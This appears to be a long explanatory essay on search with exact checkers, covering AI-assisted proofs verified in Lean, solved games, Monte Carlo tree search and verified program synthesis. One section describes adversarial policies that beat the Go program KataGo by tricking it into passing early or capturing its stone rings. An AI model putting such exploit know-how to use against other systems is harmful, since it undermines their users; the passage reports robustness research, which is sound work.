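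Alpöge says that he steered the work towards this setting and that Claude supplied the decisive step of making the chain about as long as the square root of the size of the sum over primes being bounded. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A timeline that he says Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November, though he had been thinking about the problem since he was a student. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He also warned that his description of Claude's part, which he based on a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

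This division of labour would have been nearly impossible without Lean, because no one can vouch for a 250,000-page argument by reading it, especially when its author doesn't fully understand it. It's less clear whether Lean also guided the search. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the ideas came first, but with an argument this long they probably used Lean to find out which parts were correct. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used. The news accounts also don't report the amount of computation or any failed approaches.

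An independent project began checking the files on the day of the release, and first confirmed that its copy matched Alpöge's. According to Understanding AI, a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day, 21 November, that several Lean proof checkers had verified every step. The proof is now much more likely to be valid than not, although the Collatz "disproof" showed that an invalid proof can pass more than one checker.

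Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is true of the steps, but the final theorem must also be the Riemann Hypothesis and must not rest on an extra axiom. Both are much easier to check than the proof. Mathlib already had a short statement of the hypothesis, and if the final theorem matches it, people only need to examine a few lines and the definitions they use.

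The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 20 November. Before it considers a prize, even a machine-checked solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. Lean files on a personal website are unlikely to count as a publication, so the two years have probably not begun.

### Why these successes give no scaling curve

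With exact checking, search is no longer limited by how much people can read. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, has experts grade proofs written in ordinary language. Its second round needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Reading Alpöge's Lean code at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months, but the checkers had finished by the day after its release. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared an unfinished draft with other mathematicians months earlier.

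A search with an exact checker can try far more candidates, and much longer ones, than a search that depends on human referees. Failed candidates still use computation, but nobody has to read them.

Announced successes alone don't show how quickly success grows with computation. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If there were none, the total was less than $20,000. If the model had tried a thousand problems at that price, the total would be about $2 million, or $200,000 per solution.

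The large cases also can't be combined into a scaling curve, because the problems were different, the model was still in training during the Navier–Stokes search, and human guidance ranged from a single prompt to months of collaboration. The Navier–Stokes search cost several million dollars, while a typical result in the October release took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This difference doesn't establish that Navier–Stokes needed the larger search, or that the same money would solve another Millennium problem.

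Measuring a scaling curve would require running one model on a fixed set of open problems at several budgets and reporting every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom call for such an experiment. Their own results come closest so far but include only five solved conjectures.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians object that these proofs have taught them very little. They generally accept that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but find its 166 pages extremely hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University made this complaint in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal,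 the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

One reply is that understanding can come later, and is easier to look for once people know the proof is right. Bloom has already done some of this work. While studying GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem, he found that the argument became more natural when he recast its matrices as lattices (regular grids of points). He published a sketch of the new version for other mathematicians. Alpöge says he intends to understand his proof and write it up properly, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results.

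A model can produce proofs much faster than people can digest them. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton recommended on 29 September that companies publish Lean proofs whenever possible and pay for the work of understanding them. It also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). OpenAI consulted the group about its October release, which came a week after the recommendations and contained results from such a model. OpenAI had already said that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new mathematics.

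A proof that nobody understands is more useful for some problems than for others. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalised version, and a correct proof of the assumption would make them unconditional even if no one read it. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed. Buckmaster expected the main benefit of solving that problem to be new tools for studying complicated flows, and mathematicians can't use those tools until someone has identified them in the proof.

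## Game-tree search

A search can settle a conjecture by finding one accepted proof, but to settle a game position it must find an answer to every defence. Computers have done this for checkers and Othello by following every relevant line of play until the result is known. Chess and Go programs usually have to rely on estimates from an evaluation function instead, which make them very strong but don't prove the result of a position.

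### Minimax on a small tree

Suppose White can play A, B or C, Black then has three replies, and the game ends. The table gives the results for White.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | draw | win | win | draw |
| B | loss | win | win | loss |
| C | win | draw | win | draw |

Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so each move is worth the worst result in its row. Move B wins against two of the three replies, but its value is a loss. White chooses the move with the best value, so the position is a draw. This rule, called minimax, works backwards from the final positions in a longer game, taking the best value for White at White's turns and the worst at Black's.

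The number of final positions grows exponentially with depth. With 35 moves per position, which is typical of chess, looking eight moves ahead gives 35^8 of them, or about 2.3 trillion. (A move here means one player's turn.)

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same value with less work by skipping moves that can't affect it. Suppose the search reads each row of the table from left to right. After row A, White is sure of at least a draw. The first reply to B leads to a loss for White, so B cannot be better than A and the search skips the other two replies. The second reply to C leads to a draw, so C cannot be better than A either, and the search skips the third reply. It examines six results instead of nine, and would have needed only five if the drawing reply to C had come first.

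With the best possible order of moves, b moves per position and a depth of d, alpha-beta looks at

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. To show that White gets at least a draw, the search needs one good move at each of White's turns but must try all of Black's replies. To show that White gets no more than a draw, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns but must try all of White's moves. At depth 8 with 35 moves, each of these two tasks involves 35^4 final positions, about 1.5 million, and they have one position in common. The total is about 3 million, compared with 2.3 trillion without pruning.

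The order in which moves are searched has to come from a guess about which ones are good. A bad guess slows the search but never changes the answer. Even with perfect guesses, the computation grows exponentially with depth. Each further move multiplies it by about 5.9 on average, so ten times the computation lets the search look only about 1.3 moves further ahead.

### How checkers was solved

A game can be solved to different degrees. It is *ultra-weakly* solved if the result of perfect play is known but not how to achieve it. Hex, for example, is a win for the first player, but on large boards nobody knows the winning strategy. A *weak* solution also gives a strategy from the starting position, and a *strong* solution gives the result of every position that can arise.

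Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10^20 positions on its 8 × 8 board. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a weak solution, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. The project had begun in 1989.

Part of the project worked backwards from the end of the game. A position with one piece is a win for the side that owns it. Every position with two pieces leads either to a one-piece position, whose result the computer has already computed, or to a repetition, which is a draw. Three-piece positions come next, and so on. This method, called retrograde analysis, produces an endgame table listing the exact result of every position up to a given number of pieces. The checkers table covers all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces and takes up 237 gigabytes. Some of its results would be very hard to find by looking ahead, such as a ten-piece position that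 is a forced win but takes 279 moves to demonstrate.

The other part searched forwards from the opening until every line that mattered reached a known result, usually in the table. The rules help because captures are compulsory and the number of pieces falls quickly. A managing program chose which positions to examine. For each one, the checkers program Chinook ran an alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds. If that did not settle the result, a second program spent about 100 seconds trying to prove it.

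Chinook's estimates guided the search, but the final result does not depend on them. The manager first treated every position with a high enough score as a win and every position with a low enough score as a loss, and built an outline of the proof on that basis. It then raised the threshold in steps, so it had to prove more of these results each time, until only proven results counted.

The team roughly estimated that the forward search covered 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game. Without the endgame table, alpha-beta would have needed to search about 10^21 positions, even on very optimistic assumptions. Much of the work was still unnecessary. The manager sent about 15 million positions to the solving programs, while the smallest proof tree the team could extract afterwards has 3.3 million.

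This proof is harder to check than a proof in Lean. Saving all of it would have taken tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the top of the tree and recalculates the rest on request. In a news report by Kenneth Chang, Jonathan Schaeffer called it "a computational proof" and not a formal mathematical one. The computers miscopied a single bit every few months, and when the team found such an error, it had to restart the calculation from that point.

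*Checkers Is Solved* argues that an undetected error 40 moves from the start would almost certainly not change the final result, because it would have to affect the value of every position on the way back. This is convincing for an isolated error but less so for a bug that affects many positions in the same way. One such bug can arise in a standard search that stores results by position alone. Whether a position is a draw by repetition can depend on the moves that led to it, so the search can record false draws. The checkers team developed a better method for these cases, and others independently verified some of the calculations.

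### How Othello was solved

Othello has about 10^28 possible positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports a weak solution in which perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The board starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position, and had the Othello program Edax estimate the result of each. He then chose 2,587 of them whose estimates, if all correct, would make the starting position a draw.

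To prove those estimates, his program identified which positions with 36 empty squares the proof required, and a modified version of Edax searched each one to the end of the game. Whenever an exact result contradicted an estimate, the program recalculated which further positions the proof required. It finished when no unproved position remained. In total, Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares by searching about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

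Much of this effort went into positions that Edax had already evaluated as clearly won or lost. Takizawa points out that nobody can skip these positions and still claim to have solved the game. A player who only wanted a good move would skip nearly all of them, so much of the extra computation in a proof goes into confirming a strong program's evaluations.

The estimates affected only which positions the program tried to prove, so the proof does not rely on them. It does rely on Edax and the hardware working correctly. Takizawa could not rule out hardware faults, but most of the work ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and he published the code and results so that others can repeat the calculations. The solution is also only a weak one, meaning that his program never loses from the starting position but may fail to win after an opponent's mistake.

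Smaller games have more complete solutions. Connect Four has about 10^14 positions, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) cites a strong solution that Markus Böck computed on consumer hardware. Chess is much further from being solved. It has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A program that has to move within seconds must usually act on estimates. The simplest method is to run alpha-beta to a fixed depth and apply an evaluation function to the positions at that depth. Monte Carlo tree search instead selects which lines to explore further as the search proceeds. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, made this method famous in combination with a neural network.

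Each round of the search starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined before. If the game is over at that position, the rules determine its value. Otherwise, the network estimates it. The search then includes this value in the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. After many rounds, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

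To choose a move within the tree, AlphaZero picks the move a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, Q(s, a) is the average value found so far for move a, and P(s, a) is the probability the network gives that move before any search. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c controls how much the search explores. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses c = 1.5.

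Suppose a position has had 100 visits and has two legal moves. The network gives the first a probability of 0.9, and after 95 tries its average value is 0.10. It gives the second a probability of 0.1, and after 4 tries its average value is 0.05. The formula gives 0.24 for the first move and 0.35 for the second, so the search tries the second again. If the search finds a strong reply and this try returns −0.5, the second move's average falls to −0.06 and its score under the formula falls to about 0.19. That is below the first move's 0.24, so the search goes back to the first move.

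This procedure gives an exact result the same weight as an estimate. If one line ends in checkmate, the search adds the win or loss to the same average as the estimates, whereas minimax would let that one line decide the value of the position. The average approaches the right value only as the search tries the best replies more often.

### What the convergence proof promises

AlphaZero's formula is a variant of UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). UCT has no network to suggest moves. It adds to each move's average a bonus proportional to √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), which shrinks as the search tries that move but grows slowly while it tries others. The search therefore never abandons a move completely.

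Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for decision problems of limited length, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong first move falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. Their upper bound on this probability falls as a power of the number of rounds, but the exponent can be tiny. If the best move is worth 0.1 more than the next best on a scale from 0 to 1, the exponent is about 0.000004 times an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, halving the bound takes about 2^259,000 times as many rounds.

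UCT did far better than this in their tests. On artificial games that lasted D moves, with B moves available at each position, it found the right move after roughly B^(D/2) rounds, about the same as alpha-beta at its best. But *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that UCT is extremely slow on some problems. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an error in that proof and extended it to AlphaZero's formula.

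Their example is a puzzle for one player. At each of D steps the player can stop or go on. With 20 steps, stopping at once pays 0.95, stopping at the next step pays 0.90, and so on down to zero, but going on to the very end pays 1. Every step towards the best result looks like a mistake until the last one. If the network has no preference between stopping and going on, Orseau and Munos's formula gives a minimum of 2^256 rounds, or about 10^77, before the search first reaches the best ending. (The paper's own figure for this case, 10^200, is larger than its formula gives.)

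The puzzle has only 21 endings, and the search is slow because it keeps returning to endings it has already evaluated exactly. Orseau and Munos note that their limit does not apply to a search that visits each ending only once. Such a search would need at most 21 rounds. A program can therefore avoid this slowdown by treating exact results as final and closing the branches they settle, but not if the misleading values are estimates.

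We can infer little about ordinary play from such worst cases. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that these limits do not explain why UCT does so well in Go with a practical number of rounds.

### Training and search in Hex

Chess and Go have no known perfect player to measure against. Jones (2021) avoided this problem in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by using Hex on small boards. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

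Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Each pair of versions played 1,024 games, searching 64 positions per move. Jones converted the results to Elo ratings, with perfect play set at zero. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation raised the best rating by about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's training computation therefore won roughly two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board needed roughly 100,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board.

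Jones compares this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. The game is repeated sampling with an exact checker, since each player's best draw always counts. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. One with ten times as many has odds of ten to one, which is a 400-point advantage, a little less than the 500 points Jones measured. He presents the similarity as a possible coincidence.

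He then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search with no loss of strength. Training happens once, while search is repeated at every move, so extra search uses less total compute only if the program will play few games. The trade is also limited, because each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, rising and then levelling off.

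According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, scale with training in much the same way. These results don't show that the rate carries over to chess or Go, where even the strongest programs may be far from perfect play.

### Strength and search in chess

In a 2026 chess experiment, Braun trained a network of 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. The network played against the program Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed amount of search. Braun also trained a network about one-thirteenth the size on data from the first network's games.

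| Searches per move | Elo, full network | Gain over the previous row | Elo, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | – |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 2,873 |

Search added almost 1,600 points in total, but each tenfold increase added less than the one before. The exact gains are uncertain because each rating comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The gains may have shrunk for several reasons. At 100,000 searches, the program explored 16 lines at once to save time, which can make the search less efficient. Strong players also draw more often, and 56 of the 100 games in the last match were draws. The network's errors probably matter too, since further search relies on the same network.

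The small network's results give some support to that explanation. With 100,000 searches it was about as strong as the full network with 1,000, so it needed roughly a hundred times as much search to make up for its weaker estimates. But it was not nearly a hundred times faster. In an earlier test, Braun found that a network of similar size could do only about three times as many searches as its teacher in the same time.

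Better estimates also help programs that already search deeply. *Chessformer* (2026) tested Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, with two networks of nearly the same size but different designs. The new design added over 100 Elo points at each of three time limits. By comparison, 14 months of Stockfish development between versions 16 and 17 added about 46 points in similar tests.

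### When deeper search plays worse

Deeper search usually helps a program play better, but in some artificial games it makes the program play worse. Researchers including Dana Nau discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, in the early 1980s. It surprised people because deeper search had always improved chess programs.

The effect is easiest to see in a game where every position has two moves and the results at the bottom of the tree are independent. Call a position won if the player to move can force a win, and lost otherwise. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If 61.8% of positions at one level are won, the same share is won at the next level up, because 1 − 0.618² ≈ 0.618.

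Now suppose that the evaluation function misjudges each position at the bottom with a small probability e. One level up, there are three kinds of position:

- 38% of positions are lost. The search misjudges such a position if it misjudges either of the two moves, so the chance of an error is about 2e.
- 47% are won by exactly one of the two moves. The search misjudges these if it misjudges the winning move, so the chance is about e.
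- 15% are won by both moves. The search has to misjudge both, so the chance is e², which is negligible.

The average error is 0.38 × 2e + 0.47 × e, or about 1.24e. The same factor applies at every further level as long as the errors remain small, so an error rate of 1% grows to roughly 8% after ten levels. If the evaluation function is no more accurate at the bottom of a deep search than at the bottom of a shallow one, the program would play better by searching less deeply. But if the search reaches the end of the game, e is zero and stays zero at every level.

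Real games mostly avoid lookahead pathology because they break the assumptions of this example. According to an explanation by Nau and colleagues (2010), summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function can give only a few different scores. In chess, a side that is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead after most sensible moves, so neighbouring positions have closely related values. Nau and colleagues still found pathology in certain parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah.

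Deeper search also benefits from exact results above the bottom of the tree. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same game-playing program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made the program play worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom level, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels. Chess is more like the second case, because a checkmate can end the game early.

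Nguyen and Ramanujan found that Monte Carlo tree search can also suffer from pathology. They built artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move changes the result. For the games where this happens most often, they proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if its evaluation function is perfect. The proof requires a far larger exploration constant than usual, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions. They also found pathology experimentally in a range of these games.

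To see how realistic such games are, they examined chess positions with a deep Stockfish search. In 40–50% of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a good move changed who was winning. A single mistake is therefore often decisive in chess too, though these percentages are approximate because Stockfish's evaluations are estimates.

### The opponents that beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it. The opponents could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see inside it. They learned only from games against KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

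The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early. Go ends when both players pass, and the rules for computer Go then score the board as it stands. KataGo had surrounded most of the board but left a few enemy stones in its territory, so it got no points for that area. The trick worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, but a simple restriction on passing prevented it.

The second opponent was much harder to stop. It lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat in time. The opponent otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Human experts can learn the trick and use it to beat KataGo.

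Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how often ring attacks won. Each attacker was trained or retrained for the version it faced.

| Version of KataGo | Search rounds per move | Games that the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
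| May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

With 4,096 rounds of search per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, yet it lost 97% of its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. Using about 2,400 times as much search reduced its losses only to 72%, a gain of about 130 Elo points for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, KataGo would need nearly 200 million rounds per move to win half its games against this opponent.

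The defences helped against the attacks they were designed for. After KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, it never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker to win again with a slightly different ring. They also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which it cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 rounds of search per move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

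Researchers also tried alternating nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 rounds of search, with only 26% of the defender's training computation. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 rounds, with less than 5% of the defender's computation. Changing the type of neural network did not help either.

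Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from KataGo learning mainly from games against itself, in which such rings are rarely attacked. Extra search does not easily correct this kind of error. In the pathology example, the evaluation errors were independent and so numerous that some always misled the search. KataGo's network, by contrast, probably misjudges the ring in nearly every position that the search examines, so comparing those positions reveals nothing wrong. The mistake shows up only in a line that reaches the capture or comes close to it.

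The ring attacks also show that an excellent record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a program will perform in the worst case. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, all scored exactly under the rules, but almost none of them tested its judgement of rings.

### How much comes from exact outcomes

In checkers and Othello, the proofs rely only on exact outcomes. The searches used estimates to choose what to prove first, which saved a great deal of work but did not affect the answer.

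In ordinary play, most of the gain in strength probably comes from estimates. Even with perfect pruning, a search with 35 moves per position and 100,000 final positions looks only six or seven moves ahead. Monte Carlo tree search looks further along the most promising lines, but the games in Braun's training lasted about 104 moves on average, so a search near the opening almost never reaches the end. Search still improves play because positions a few moves later are often easier to evaluate. For example, the network may overrate a move that loses a piece, but give a lower estimate once the piece is gone. Near the end of a game, or when there is a forced checkmate, the search uses exact results instead.

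No experiment described here measures the two contributions separately in a real game. Abramson's comparison comes closest, because it changed only where the program could recognise a win, but it used artificial games. A similar experiment in chess could give an endgame table to one of two otherwise identical programs and compare how much each gains from additional search.

Exact outcomes also help search indirectly, since AlphaZero-style networks learn to estimate the value of a position from the results of finished games. These estimates are still approximate because they reflect what usually happens in positions like the ones the network has played, and an opponent can win by steering the game towards unfamiliar positions.

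## Finding programs that meet a complete specification

A proof that a program is correct has to cover every input, just as a winning strategy in a game needs an answer to every defence. Tests can't cover every input. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and unit tests try perhaps a few dozen. A proof can cover them all without running the program, because each step holds for an arbitrary input.

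The specification usually has two parts. A precondition P says which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q says how the output must relate to the input. To verify a program C is to prove that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

For a program that sorts lists of numbers, the postcondition must require the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. If it required only order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for every list, such as 1, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, so they are a complete specification of what a sorting program returns. They do not limit how long it takes. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one would also pass, although a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 rearrangements.

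### Learning from counterexamples

Proving or refuting every candidate program would make the search very slow. Counterexample-guided synthesis avoids most of these proof attempts by first testing each candidate on a few inputs and attempting a proof only if it passes. When a proof attempt fails, it produces an input on which the candidate is wrong, and the search adds that input to its tests.

Suppose the task is to write a function of two numbers, a and b, that returns the larger one. The specification requires the output to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The search builds programs from a, b, comparisons and if-then-else, and it tries shorter programs first.

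| Round | Test inputs so far | Candidate | Result of checking every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a | wrong on (0, 1), where it returns 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | b | wrong on (1, 0), where it returns 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | if a ≥ b then a, else b | no counterexample exists |

The checker is typically a SAT solver or an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic and other kinds of data. As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains, the solver looks for an input that makes the candidate violate the specification. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is correct for every input. The third-round candidate has only two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as both. Otherwise it returns b, which is larger than a.

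Each counterexample rules out many programs at once. The input (0, 1) eliminates the program a and every other program that returns 0 there. But if the search can use a richer set of operations, more wrong programs will fit any given set of tests, and the loop will probably need more rounds.

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, describes three ways to find the next candidate: listing expressions in order of size, having a solver construct one that fits the tests, and making random edits. One of its examples shows how easily a specification can be incomplete. The specification requires only that f(a, b) = f(b, a) and that f(a, b) is at least a. The conditional program from the table satisfies this, but so does a program that returns the larger number plus one.

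The loop can sometimes show that no solution exists. Suppose it is searching for a program that returns the larger of a and b, but may use only a, b, 0, 1 and addition. Every program it can write computes m·a + n·b + c for some whole numbers m, n and c. The input (0, 0) requires c = 0, (0, 1) then requires n = 1, and (1, 0) requires m = 1. That leaves a + b, which returns 2 on the input (1, 1) instead of 1. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) uses the same four inputs to prove that a restricted set of programs contains none that computes the maximum. Sampling from a language model can't prove that no solution exists, however many attempts fail.

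The guarantee depends on the checker covering every input. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that some versions of the method use a checker that can find counterexamples but cannot certify that a program is correct. A candidate that passes such a checker has been tested only on a well-chosen set of inputs.

### Searching for shorter programs

Superoptimisation searches for the shortest program that does the same thing as an existing one. The existing program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. This specification is complete because it fixes the output for every input, but the new program must also reproduce any bugs in the old one.

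The method dates from 1987, when Massalin described it in *Superoptimizer*. The search tries every sequence of one machine instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one matches the original program. One test case was a function that returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on the sign of a number. A compiler turned it into nine instructions and clever programmers could write it in six, but the search found a version with four.

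At first, Massalin compared programs exactly by turning each into a logical formula. This handled about 40 programs a second, enough to search programs of up to three instructions in a reasonable time. Running each candidate on a few chosen inputs instead raised the speed to 50,000 a second. Massalin planned to apply the exact comparison only to candidates that passed these tests, but for most interesting programs the formulas did not fit in memory, so Massalin inspected the surviving programs by hand and had not yet found a wrong one. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, points out that passing the tests does not guarantee an exact match.

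The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. Massalin's search reached 12 instructions in several hours. Five hours at 50,000 programs a second would be 900 million programs, or about 5.6^12, so the search can have tried only five or six options per instruction on average. It kept the number that low by using a small part of the instruction set and skipping sequences known to be wasteful. Even so, a computer a thousand times faster could only reach programs about four instructions longer in the same time. Massalin produced the longest program, which converts eight-digit decimal numbers to binary, by splitting the problem into three parts.

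### What a model has to write

Language models can propose far longer programs than exhaustive search can reach. But these programs usually contain loops, and a proof has to hold however many times each loop runs. The standard tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves.

A program that finds where a target value first appears in a sorted list can keep two markers, lo at the start of the list and hi just past the end. At each step it compares the target with the item halfway between the markers. If the item is smaller, lo moves just past it. Otherwise, hi moves to it. The invariant is that every item before lo is smaller than the target and every item from hi onwards is at least as large. This holds at the start, when both groups are empty, and each step preserves it. When the markers meet, they are at the first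 item that is not smaller than the target, so the program only has to check whether that item equals the target. The proof must also show that the loop ends, which it does because the distance between the markers shrinks at every step.

In Dafny, a language for verified programs, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, people write specifications and invariants next to the code. The tool turns these into logical conditions, and an SMT solver tries to prove each one. In Lean, the proof has to spell out more of the steps. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) cites a test on 77 classical algorithms with equivalent specifications in all three. Gemini 3 Flash verified 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. But Lean shows what remains to be proved after a failed attempt, whereas a solver may only time out. Lean's users also have to trust only a small kernel instead of an entire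 solver.

### Every theorem in VeriContest

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) collects 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with a Rust solution, a Verus specification and a Verus proof. In its tests, models received the specification and the code and had to write the proof. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 13.82% of the problems with one attempt at each. On a subset of 200 problems, ten independent attempts raised its score from 10.5% to 20.5%. Repairing the same proof over ten rounds, using Verus's error messages, raised the score much more, from 14.5% to 48.5%.

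In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that AI agents had proved all 1,007 problems in a slightly earlier version of the benchmark. Their company, Asymptotic, makes the verifier. The verifier restates each Verus specification in its own format, then translates the specification and the Rust code into Lean. Every loop becomes a recursive function, and any arithmetic that could overflow returns either a number or an error. The translation produced 1,325 theorems because some problems needed more than one.

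A fixed sequence of tactics ran on each theorem first. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 then had up to three hours and 40 official checks to complete the proof, and could run Lean freely on drafts. It could not change the code or the theorem, and could use only Lean's three standard axioms.

The agents proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, with three working at a time. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

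A second run gave every theorem to a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, and passed only its failures to Opus. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, which excludes some sessions whose usage wasn't recorded. This saving is safe because an exact checker rejects any invalid proof from Luna, and the theorem then goes to Opus, the better model.

Letting a model think longer sometimes helped a great deal. Serbanuta and colleagues gave the ten most expensive theorems of the second run to another cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5. At its lowest effort setting, it stopped without a proof on all ten, within about two minutes each. At each of its two highest settings, it proved all ten.

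### Why a perfect score was possible

The jump from 13.82% to 100% exaggerates the progress, because the first figure came from one attempt without feedback and the second from many checks and revisions. The models were also different. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts to revise each proof. It succeeded on 49, 18 of them on the first attempt. So a newer model with feedback can solve nearly all of these problems without Lean.

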